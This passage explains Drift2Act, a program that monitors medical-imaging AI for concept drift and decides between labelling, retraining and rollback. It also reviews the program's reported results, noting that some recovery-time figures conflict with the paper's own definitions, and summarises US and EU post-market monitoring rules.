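where $G(d,a)$ is the benefit of the action if the diagnosis is right, $c(a)$ is its cost and $\lambda$ sets how much costs matter. Suppose retraining would prevent 500 errors after concept drift and none otherwise, and the hospital considers its cost equal to 150 errors. If concept drift has a probability of 20%, retraining prevents 100 errors on average and isn't worth the cost. At 40%, it prevents 200 and is worth it. Spending a little on labels first could therefore save the cost of a needless retraining.

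A safety rule overrides these scores. The program checks a random sample of recent predictions against true labels and computes an upper confidence bound on the error rate. If the bound exceeds a limit, the program hands cases to people and schedules a rollback or retraining. A minimum wait between retrainings keeps the program from reacting repeatedly to the same change.

This rule can use many labels. With a limit of 20%, a 5% chance of the bound ever failing and an observed error rate of 5%, the published formula requires about 350 labels for the first check and 580 for the hundredth, though overlapping checks can share labels. With a limit of 8%, the first check alone would need about 12,700, which is six weeks of the hospital's X-rays. A bound that used the low variance of rare errors would need far fewer. The check covers only predictions whose labels have arrived, so it can't show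 that yesterday's predictions were safe.

Lamaakal and colleagues tested the program on tissue scans from a sequence of hospitals, with labels arriving 50 steps late and a limit of 20%.

| Method | Total cost | Steps above the limit | Recovery time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms without action | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |
| Retraining on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 96 |
| Constant adaptation | 58.0 | 3 | 74 |
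| Drift2Act without the safety rule | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
| Drift2Act | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |

The results favour Drift2Act, but they conflict with the paper's definitions. The paper defines recovery time as the number of steps from the start of drift until the error rate is within the limit. If the rate never exceeded the limit, the recovery time should be 0, not 62. The figures for alarms without action have the same problem, with 210 steps to recover but only 46 above the limit. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the general design is more convincing than the measured advantage.

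### Regulatory duties

In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries linked to any medical device, but the Food and Drug Administration's guidance on monitoring AI devices after release is still a draft. MedTech Dive reports that the agency published the draft in January 2025 and plans to finalise it. For retraining, the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a manufacturer can change an approved device without a new supplement if the change follows a plan the agency has already authorised and the device remains safe and effective. In the European Union, Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and review performance data throughout the system's life. An amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026 and postpones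 the obligations for high-risk systems. For safety components covered by EU product-safety laws, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The delay may not cover monitoring, because Digital Policy Alert lists that duty as applicable since 2 August 2026 for some of the same products.
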